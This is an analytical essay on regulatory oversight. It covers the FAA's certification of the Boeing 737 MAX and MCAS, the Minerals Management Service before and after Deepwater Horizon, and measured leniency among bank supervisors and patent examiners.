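On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

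In November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. Officials deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft order. In December FAA staff estimated that without a fix, 15 more fatal crashes could kill more than 2,900 people over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

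The estimate was not an obvious reason to ground the fleet immediately. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 45 years, there would be one every three years, or about 0.22 expected crashes during an eight-month fix. At roughly 190 deaths per crash, that is about 43 expected deaths. The figure for the first few months would be lower because the fleet was still small. An official could have weighed this against the certain cost of grounding every MAX and decided to wait.

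But 43 expected deaths is a lot to accept to keep one model in service, and the FAA had reasons to distrust its own estimate. Boeing told the agency in December that it had never tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

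The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, although HSToday notes that he criticised parts of its work. If the FAA did follow its usual process, that process was poorly suited to a new aircraft whose first crash had revealed a system most pilots had never heard of.

### Capture, concealment and thin staffing

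The House committee's Democratic staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture", but their clearest examples concern design decisions other than those behind the crashes. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of employees in the certification service said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

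The agency was also lenient when it caught Boeing breaking rules. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations into problems such as tools left inside aircraft and falsified records from subcontractors. It settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment equaled a little over five hours of Boeing's 2018 gross profit, which was almost $20 billion.

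Investigators for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, even after the crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was then deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The investigators also said that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

Capture is a weaker explanation for the original approval of MCAS. If the FAA had been willing to approve whatever Boeing wanted, Boeing would have had little need to disguise the software. But Boeing's staff planned how to describe MCAS, and its chief technical pilot wrote in 2017 that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for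 pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

Boeing concealed other faults too. More than 80% of MAX aircraft lacked a working cockpit alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative accepted its plan to delay the fix until 2020. The company did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

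Delegation made such concealment easier because the people acting for the FAA depended on Boeing for their jobs. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The international panel also found evidence of such pressure, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. A company that pressures its own employees can weaken a safety finding without influencing anyone at the FAA.

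The shortage of government engineers was a problem even where Boeing was honest. The panel doubted that 24 engineers could handle both the items the FAA had kept and its oversight of Boeing. In 2015 the inspector general had found that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many staff it needed, and that its checks on companies often found paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned in February 2017 that audits after approval were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in more government jobs, but the MAX soon became a strong example of the problem they had described.

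Boeing most likely won approval for MCAS by misleading the FAA, which had too few engineers to notice. As in Laffont and Tirole's work, Boeing gained power from knowing things that the FAA could learn only from Boeing. Capture may still have contributed indirectly, because manufacturers had pressed for the delegation that left the FAA so dependent on them. But a tougher FAA with the same 24 engineers might also have missed MCAS.

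The inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process gave poor guidance on adding new technology to an old model. According to Airfreight.news, he also found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's representatives and was still short of engineers.

### The case for delegation

American aviation became extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification. The FAA and its predecessors have relied on them for more than half a century, and regulators in other countries also delegate certification work. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on commercial flights in the United States had fallen by 95% in 20 years. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on about 90 million flights.

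This record is better evidence for delegation in general than for the programme the FAA introduced in the 2000s. Many of the aircraft flying between 2010 and 2018 were certified under the older system, in which the FAA chose the individual engineers. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the newer programme, and the FAA grounded both, the 787 in 2013 because of battery fires. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed a great deal to the record.

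A stronger defence is that nobody has a practical substitute for the manufacturers' knowledge. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency was defending its own system, so the estimate may be high. Even at that figure, the cost would have been only about $2.20 for each of the 811 million domestic passengers American airlines carried that year. Finding the people would be much harder. Most engineers who understand a new flight-control system well enough to judge it work for the company that designed it, and once they moved to the government, they would start to fall behind on later designs.

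Outside assessors, like those who would judge AI developers under the proposed FRONTIER Act, would not report to the manufacturer's managers, but they would start out knowing less about the design.

A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The House committee thought a full review might have revealed how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft. The international panel took a position between the two and wanted the FAA to be more directly involved in safety-critical work, which would leave routine findings with the manufacturers.

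The FAA's mistake was to delegate the safety assessment of MCAS, a new system that could overpower the pilots. A few well-informed government engineers could have reviewed it without taking over all 91 tasks, and that seems the most useful lesson from the case. But they would have had to recognise which task mattered, and Boeing's description of MCAS made this difficult.

### Stricter rules and slower approvals

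The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. In 2019 the FAA had also taken over the final airworthiness checks on every new MAX.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The agency approves individual representatives again, and company managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Before delegating the review of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions address the failures in the MCAS review quite directly, but they depend on FAA staff having time to read what Boeing sends them.

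Congress was less firm about another part of the law, which barred the FAA after December 2022 from certifying airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not ready by then, and Boeing said it might cancel the MAX 10. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements. Even after 346 deaths, a manufacturer with thousands of workers could persuade politicians to relax a rule they had written two years earlier.

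The approvals were still slow. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, and the FAA certified it in August 2026, more than four years late, according to Slotnick's *FAA certifies smallest Boeing 737 MAX after years of delays* (2026). ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reports that the agency first required a new engine anti-ice system that would not overheat, as well as changes to the flight-control software and cockpit alerts. The MAX 10 followed in October. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, after almost 1,000 test flights.

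This delay is hard to attribute entirely to overcaution, because some of it was spent repairing real defects. But the FAA treated new and existing aircraft differently. It kept a new model off the market because of a fault in the anti-ice system, while letting earlier MAX models with the same system keep flying, with instructions to pilots to limit its use. Those earlier aircraft also have until October 2029 to receive the improved angle-of-attack protections that the MAX 10 has now.

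The companies that lost from the delay were also unusually easy to identify. Airlines have 1,555 MAX 10s on order, and they and Boeing could tell Congress exactly what they were waiting for. Passengers lost less because airlines could keep flying older aircraft or buy other models.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills the space for an exit the airline does not need, blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Boeing workers had removed it at the factory to allow a repair and had not refitted four bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft and limited Boeing's 737 production to 38 a month.

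The blowout was caused by a manufacturing error, so stricter design review would not have prevented it. The FAA had done the airworthiness check on this aircraft itself, which suggests that moving the final check from Boeing to the government was not enough either. By then the panelling had hidden the plug, so an inspector would have had to catch the mistake earlier on the production line. An inspector general's audit later found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

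The FAA began relaxing its controls in 2025. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Power | After the crashes or the blowout | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on new designs | Boeing keeps delegated authority, under the tighter 2020 law | Still delegated, under a three-year renewal from June 2025 |
| Airworthiness certificates for each 737 MAX | FAA only from 2019, then alternating weeks from September 2025 | Boeing, since July 2026 |
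| Airworthiness certificates for each 787 | FAA only from 2022, then alternating weeks from September 2025 | Boeing, since July 2026 |
| Monthly limit on 737 production | 38 from January 2024, then 42 in 2025 | 47 |

The alternating weeks gave the FAA an unusually direct test of whether Boeing was more lenient than the agency's inspectors. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that over eight months, the agency's findings on production quality were similar whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. This is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but the company's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its inspectors, and they may be less careful now that the trial is over. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same faults.

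FAA head Bryan Bedford told Shepardson that he wanted to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the rules. He has also argued that giving up the final checks lets government inspectors look for defects earlier in production (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). After the door plug failure, earlier inspection is a sensible use of their time, provided the FAA keeps enough inspectors in the factories.

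Boeing wants to build more than 47 of its 737s a month and has opened another assembly line for them in Everett, Washington. On 23 November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA had added the 737 to the factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line or raise its production rate.

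## Offshore drilling oversight before and after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, oversaw oil and gas drilling in federal waters from 1982 to 2010. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP had needed MMS's permission to drill, but MMS also sold the drilling rights and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Many people blamed the disaster on that combination of jobs.

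### Three jobs in one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and policed safety on their rigs and platforms. It brought in about $13 billion in a typical year, making it one of the government's largest sources of income apart from taxes. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, the agency had about 1,600 staff.

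The Interior Department's September 2010 *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, and five inspectors for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey thought they had received too little training.

The agency also struggled to compete with oil companies for engineers. In 2010, the median American petroleum engineer earned about $114,000, more than the federal pay scale allowed for most engineers below management. From 2012, Congress let the agency's successors pay up to 25% above the usual scale, but by then the industry had spent two decades moving into deeper water. The agency's budget was lowest in 1996, just as that move was speeding up.

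### Gifts and friendships

The Interior Department's inspector general twice found improper relationships between Minerals Management Service (MMS) staff and oil companies. *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees* (Devaney, 2008) described three investigations into more than a dozen current and former employees. The worst conduct was in the Denver office that ran the royalty-in-kind programme, under which companies paid royalties in oil and the government sold it. Federal News Network reports that nearly a third of one division's staff had improperly taken gifts from oil and gas companies. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior IG's probe finds wide range of improper behavior* (2008) reports that employees also did paid outside work, used illegal drugs and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. One former employee pleaded guilty to a crime, and prosecutors declined to charge two others.

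These people sold oil and had no part in approving wells. The second report, Kendall's *Investigative Report* (2010), is more relevant because it concerned inspectors. It described gifts from production companies to staff at the Lake Charles district office in Louisiana, including hunting trips and a trip to a college football game. She said the conduct dated from before 2007. One inspector had also checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

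But the New Orleans district office, not Lake Charles, handled the Macondo permits. The blog post *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (offshoreenergy, 2011) quotes the chief counsel of the national commission on the spill, whose team found no evidence that ethical lapses played any role in the blowout. The gifts are good evidence that the agency was badly run, but they do not explain its decisions about the Macondo well.

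### What the agency approved

In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved BP's exploration plan without a detailed environmental review of the well. It used a categorical exclusion, an exemption for types of project that an agency expects to do little damage. MMS granted hundreds of these exemptions in the Gulf every year. In the plan, BP called a large spill unlikely. BP's separate spill-response plan for the Gulf, which MMS also accepted, listed walruses as local wildlife, though none live there, and named as an expert a scientist who had died years earlier.

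President Obama blamed the exemptions on a law that gave the agency only 30 days to review an exploration plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Minerals Management Service* disagrees, because a 2008 lawsuit had established that the 30 days begin only when the agency declares the plan complete. MMS could therefore have made time for a review, but only by delaying a company. A review would probably not have examined the cement or the pressure tests that later failed, but it might have forced BP to explain how it would stop a leak a mile underwater, which nobody knew how to do quickly.

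MMS relied heavily on the industry for technical rules. Its regulations included nearly 100 standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US agency lets oil industry write offshore drilling rules*. The institute represents oil companies and lobbies for them. Relying on its engineers had much the same justification as letting Boeing's employees certify aircraft, which was that they knew the equipment best. But the institute argued that its standards were better for the industry's profits than rules written by MMS would have been.

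The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, is the last defence if a well goes out of control. Its blind shear ram is supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. A 2002 study for the Minerals Management Service (MMS) found that the rams on several new rigs might fail to cut the pipe under realistic conditions. In 2003 the agency began requiring companies to show that their rams could cut the pipe. The MMS engineer who approved BP's drilling permit testified in 2010 that he had not checked for this evidence and that nobody had told him to.

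BP changed its plans repeatedly in the well's last week. MMS approved one change to the permit within minutes. On 16 April BP asked to set a cement plug unusually deep when it temporarily closed the well, and the agency agreed in less than 90 minutes. The rig was costing BP about $1 million a day, so any delay would have been expensive and obvious. As at the FDA, work could not proceed until the agency acted, but the official reviewing the request faced an impatient company and had few specific rules to enforce.

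### The blowout and the commission's verdict

Drillers fill a well with heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas. Before the Deepwater Horizon could leave the Macondo well, its crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, so the cement at the bottom would have to hold back the oil and gas. To test the cement, they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing its way in. The results showed that it was, but BP's staff and the crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, persuaded themselves that the test had succeeded. They removed more mud, and that evening gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well, and oil flowed for 87 days.

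In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that the blowout was preventable. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. The commission also found government oversight inadequate. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) did not require the pressure test that the crew misread and had no detailed rules for testing the cement, according to a passage reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

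A joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the agency that replaced MMS was less critical, finding "no evidence" that the rules in force had caused the blowout but accepting that they could be improved. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticises this conclusion. The two findings are compatible if "caused" means "made the accident happen", since no rule required the crew to ignore the test. But a regulator's job is to make such mistakes less likely, and a required procedure with a clear definition of failure would have made the test result harder to explain away.

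The death rate among offshore workers before the spill is a better sign that American oversight was lax. The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die, per hour worked, as those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

### Combined duties or political priorities

Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, broke up MMS within weeks of the blowout because he thought its missions conflicted. In theory, an agency that earns billions from drilling has a reason to avoid rules that slow drilling, and its managers will spend their time on whatever brings in money. Former MMS directors told the commission that royalties had taken up most of their time. Critics had made a similar argument about the Atomic Energy Commission, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report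 Volume 4* (2016) lists that agency's breakup among the precedents for an independent offshore regulator.

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, challenges this explanation. His statistical comparison of federal agencies partly supports it, since regulators with other duties tended to perform worse. But he doubts that combining duties caused the failure at MMS. The royalty staff worked mainly in Denver and the offshore safety staff mainly in the Gulf region, under different managers. He thinks that the agency neglected safety because Congress and successive presidents wanted more oil and revenue, and that they would have wanted the same from a separate safety agency. Dividing an agency also has a drawback, because officials who lease an area and officials who approve wells there need much of the same information.

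The political record fits his account well. In 1995 Congress reduced royalties on new deepwater leases to encourage drilling. In 2008, when petrol was expensive, it let a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts lapse. Three weeks before the blowout, Obama proposed opening new areas. *Why Agencies Fail* argues that MMS was doing exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf expected when it hurried BP's permits.

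The difference in inspector staffing between the Pacific and Gulf coasts also supports Carrigan's argument. The same agency, with the same three jobs, had about ten times as many inspectors per facility in the Pacific as in the Gulf. Californians had opposed drilling since a large spill near Santa Barbara in 1969, while many families in Louisiana depended on it. The comparison is rough because many Gulf facilities were small and simple, but the agency's structure cannot explain the difference.

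His point about separate offices is less convincing. It shows that safety staff had little to do with collecting royalties, but the same regional director oversaw both leasing and safety in the Gulf. An official responsible for both could still favour quick development without any role in collecting royalties.

Political priorities do not rule out capture either. Stigler and Peltzman expected an industry to work through politicians, so pressure from Gulf-state members of Congress could be a result of the industry's influence. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether voters wanted the policy too. In 2008 polls, most Americans supported more offshore drilling, but they had not asked for weak rules on cement, and hardly any of them knew what the rules were.

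The best evidence of capture comes from technical disputes that the public never noticed. In 1991 MMS proposed that each company adopt a formal system for identifying and managing hazards. The industry asked for a voluntary standard instead, and the agency agreed. It was still trying to make part of the standard compulsory when Macondo blew out. Companies also fought a proposal that they report all unintended gas releases, and in 2003 the White House opposed the agency's attempt to collect better data on such warning signs. The industry deliberately resisted safety measures and got much of what it wanted, which comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test.

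The commission held industry, members of Congress and several administrations responsible along with MMS, because they had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight. That seems right. Politicians set the agency's general direction, and the industry used the freedom this gave it to keep particular rules weak. Combining three jobs in one agency probably made matters worse, but a separate safety agency with the same budget, answering to the same politicians, would have been lax too.

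### The moratorium

In late May 2010 the administration halted deepwater drilling for six months, which idled 33 rigs. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order in June because the government had not justified stopping every rig after one accident. Inspectors had visited most of the other rigs since the blowout and found few serious problems. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a revised order in July and lifted it in October, about seven weeks early, but his department did not approve another deepwater well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011.

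The Interior Department had asked outside engineers to review a report on drilling safety, and White House edits to the report made it look as if they had endorsed the moratorium. Several of the engineers objected publicly. The inspector general confirmed that the wording was misleading but did not find that anyone had intended to mislead.

The dispute was over whether the risk of another spill justified the cost of idling the rigs, which rough figures can illustrate. If the 33 rigs would have drilled 60 wells in six months, and each well had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a spill costing $40 billion, the expected damage would be $800 million. Leaving 33 rigs idle for 180 days at $500,000 a day each costs almost $3 billion, not counting anyone else's losses. On these assumptions the moratorium was a mistake, and the risk would have to be nearly four times as great to justify it.

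Some pause in drilling after the Deepwater Horizon accident was reasonable. The accident had shown that officials knew less about blowout preventers than they thought, and for most of the summer the ships and crews needed for another spill were busy with the first. But the moratorium's breadth looks overcautious, because a shorter halt, with rigs returning as they passed new tests, would have dealt with much of this risk at a lower cost.

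The government estimated that the drilling halt temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the Gulf region, and the commission met rig workers who were struggling to pay their bills and keep their homes. These workers knew exactly which decision had put them out of work, and their politicians quickly took up the complaint, whereas Friedman expected the victims of a regulator's refusal to stay silent.

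### Stricter rules, then looser ones

Salazar first separated royalty collection from leasing and safety, and then, in October 2011, separated leasing from safety. Interior also introduced rules on cementing and pressure tests and required the hazard-management systems it had proposed in 1991. The commission wanted Congress to protect the safety regulator from politics by giving its director a fixed term and secure funding. Congress never did, so the president could still remove the new bureau's director at any time.

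| Period | Leasing | Safety | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| October 2010 to September 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement | Same bureau | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| October 2011 to July 2026 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Since July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

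The most important new rule, the well-control rule of April 2016, took six years. It required stronger blowout preventers, with equipment to centre the pipe so that the rams could cut it, because the pipe at Macondo had buckled out of position. It also required that engineers on shore be able to monitor risky wells in real time and that outside organisations approved by the bureau check the equipment.

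In 2019 the Trump administration loosened the rule. It left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged, but it no longer required the bureau to approve the outside checkers, relaxed the requirements for monitoring from shore, and let some companies test blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14. Some of this was defensible, since frequent testing wears out the equipment. The Biden administration restored several of the stricter requirements in 2023. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program judges that oversight improved for six years after the spill and peaked at the end of Obama's presidency.

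These reversals help test Carrigan's argument. The safety bureau neither sold leases nor collected royalties throughout the period, yet its rules became stricter or looser when the presidency changed hands. Separation may still have helped in less visible ways, such as giving inspectors a boss whose only concern was safety. But it did not give the bureau the political autonomy the commission had wanted.

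### The merger of 2026

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would reunite the bureaus responsible for offshore leasing and safety. Its *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) promised better coordination and no loss of safety standards. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on 10 July. According to the order, the two bureaus had duplicated each other's managers and computer systems. It keeps royalties separate to avoid a conflict of interest, leaves existing regulations in force, and requires the new director to expand the inspection programme and report on it within a year.

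The order also says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' mistakes, not the organisation of MMS. This is accurate about the immediate causes, but the commission also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. The merger restores the link between leasing and safety, which was probably a greater danger at MMS than the link between royalties and safety.

The environmental group NRDC makes this objection in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. Former investigators of the old system have also warned that safety could suffer (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation shortly before Burgum signed the order (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

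On Carrigan's argument, the merger matters less than what the administration wants from the new agency. The order openly states that reunification will help advance the president's "energy dominance" agenda. In August the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). A move like this gives other officials a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they regulate, though it is not evidence that he favoured Halliburton while in office.

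## Measured leniency among bank supervisors and patent examiners

Researchers can measure how much a regulatory decision depends on who makes it by studying American banks and patents. State and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks, and the Patent Office assigns similar applications to its examiners more or less at random. Investigators of a disaster like the Macondo blowout cannot make a similar comparison, because they cannot give the same permit to a different official to see whether the first one was unusually lenient.

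### The same bank under two supervisors

An American bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined its system and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Under a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, the state and federal supervisors take turns examining most of these banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months.

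After an examination, supervisors rate a bank from 1 for sound to 5 for in severe trouble. A worse rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from merging or opening branches. A bank can protest against a harsh rating, but ratings are confidential, so its depositors never see a generous one. If the supervisor does nothing, the bank stays open and keeps its old rating.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) analysed about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. State and federal supervisors took turns examining each bank on a preset schedule, so a bank in trouble could not choose the more lenient one. Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state ratings, equivalent to marking down roughly one bank in ten by a full point. The gap was widest for management quality, which leaves the most room for judgement.

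| Change in rating | Share made by federal supervisors | Share made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |

The sample covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because weaker banks are not in the rotation. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told American Banker (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*) that the results hold when weaker banks are included.

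During federal periods, banks responded to the stricter supervisor by holding slightly more capital and reporting slightly more bad loans and lower profits. Some began adjusting their accounts up to six months before a federal examination, so the gap might have been larger without this preparation.

Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that the gap in ratings arose because the states were too soft, rather than because the federal agencies were too harsh. The gap was about 40% larger in states whose bank-failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also larger where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Lending grew no more slowly in federal periods, which suggests that federal agencies were not too harsh, although a year or so may be too short to show an effect.

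The link between leniency and bank failures may not be causal, because a local recession could both make banks fail and make state officials reluctant to act. The researchers therefore looked at individual banks and found that a bank was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later if its past federal ratings had exceeded its state ratings by one standard deviation more. This held after they allowed for the bank's earlier ratings and for how often its supervisors disagreed in either direction. But they counted a bank as in serious trouble when its rating reached 4 or 5, so the outcome also depended on examiners' judgement. They accept that some bank failures are worth tolerating for the sake of useful lending, which makes it hard to say how strict a supervisor should be.

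Halving the number of federal examinations seems to have made supervision more lenient overall. The two supervisors had examined these banks together until the rotation began. After the change, the banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points and they reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks outside the scheme. This is better evidence than the pattern within the rotation, where states often upgraded banks and partly undid the federal downgrades. Because of that pattern, Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the rotation pairs a quick check with a thorough one, but some of the banks may have fixed their problems by the time the state examiner arrived.

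### Why the states were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for state regulators' leniency: concern for the local economy, lack of resources, and corruption or capture. Concern for the local economy had the most support. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% larger when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% larger when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. State officials were therefore most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks were more likely to be in trouble.

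State supervisors can be lenient without any pressure from banks. Closing a bank immediately reduces local jobs and lending, while the FDIC's insurance fund, which banks across the country pay into, bears much of the cost if the bank stays open and later fails. A state supervisor therefore feels a large share of the harm from strictness and a smaller share of the harm from leniency.

States with more experienced examiners gave ratings closer to the federal ones, and there was weaker evidence that training helped. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, so hiring more people may do little if they are inexperienced.

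The researchers found little sign of corruption. State supervisors were no more lenient in states where prosecutors had convicted more officials. They also tested for effects of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. States that lost more examiners to the financial industry were stricter, with a gap about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation of extra departures. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, those states should have been more lenient.

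This is weaker evidence against favouritism than it appears. Agarwal and colleagues also treat departures as a sign of skill, because banks want to hire able examiners. If able examiners are both stricter and more employable, their strictness could hide some leniency toward future employers. And a state average cannot show whether an examiner was lenient toward the bank that later hired him.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

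The rotation matters to the research because banks could otherwise choose their supervisor by changing their charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the federal regulator of thrifts, savings banks that specialise in home loans. It depended on fees from them, so it lost income when a thrift left and gained income when a bank joined.

In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift, which put it under the OTS's supervision. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the federal inquiry into the financial crisis found that Countrywide switched because its previous regulators had become more critical. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was scrutinising Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked a risky type of mortgage the company sold.

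Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift supervised by the OTS, failed in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history and would have used up the whole deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the business. A congressional investigation largely blamed delayed action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The OTS merged into the OCC in 2011.

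Fees alone cannot explain Countrywide's choice, since the OCC also charged the banks it supervised. The ratings also leave it unclear whether the OTS was unusually lenient. Thrifts did not rotate between supervisors, so Agarwal and colleagues could only compare institutions that changed regulators. They estimated that the OTS was 0.15 points more lenient than state regulators, but the margin of error was too wide to draw any conclusion.

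The states provide broader evidence on the same incentive. They charge banks fees that rise with their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. State supervisors were especially lenient toward larger banks, which pay more and can more easily afford to change charter. More new banks also opened in states with more lenient supervisors. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so supervisors' concern for jobs or lack of expertise could also explain the leniency.

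### Patent examiners and their future employers

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or using an invention for a limited time. It does not give permission to sell a product, but an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office still faces a choice much like an approval body's. The inventor has no patent unless the examiner grants one. If she is too strict, the inventor loses protection and knows whom to blame. If she is too generous, the harm falls on competitors and customers, most of whom never heard of the application.

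Most inventors hire a law firm to handle their patent applications, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent lawyer can earn $160,000. The examiner also knows which firm is handling each application. For example, the Patent Office's cover sheet for the 1998 application for PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, named the examiner and the law firm but not Google.

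In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office sends each application to a specialist group and then assigns it to an examiner almost at random, so examiners could not pick strong applications from firms they liked. The researchers compared each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusted for some firms filing better applications than others.

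Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms. The average grant rate was 63%. Examiners also favoured firms they might have joined, with grant rates 5 points higher for other firms in the future employer's postcode and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

Two further results make it less likely that examiners granted these firms more patents because their applications were good, and later joined them out of admiration for that work. The extra leniency averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when fewer firms were hiring. Examiners who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to look for work. Loyalty to a home region does not explain this preference, because examiners who stayed at the Patent Office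 did not show it.

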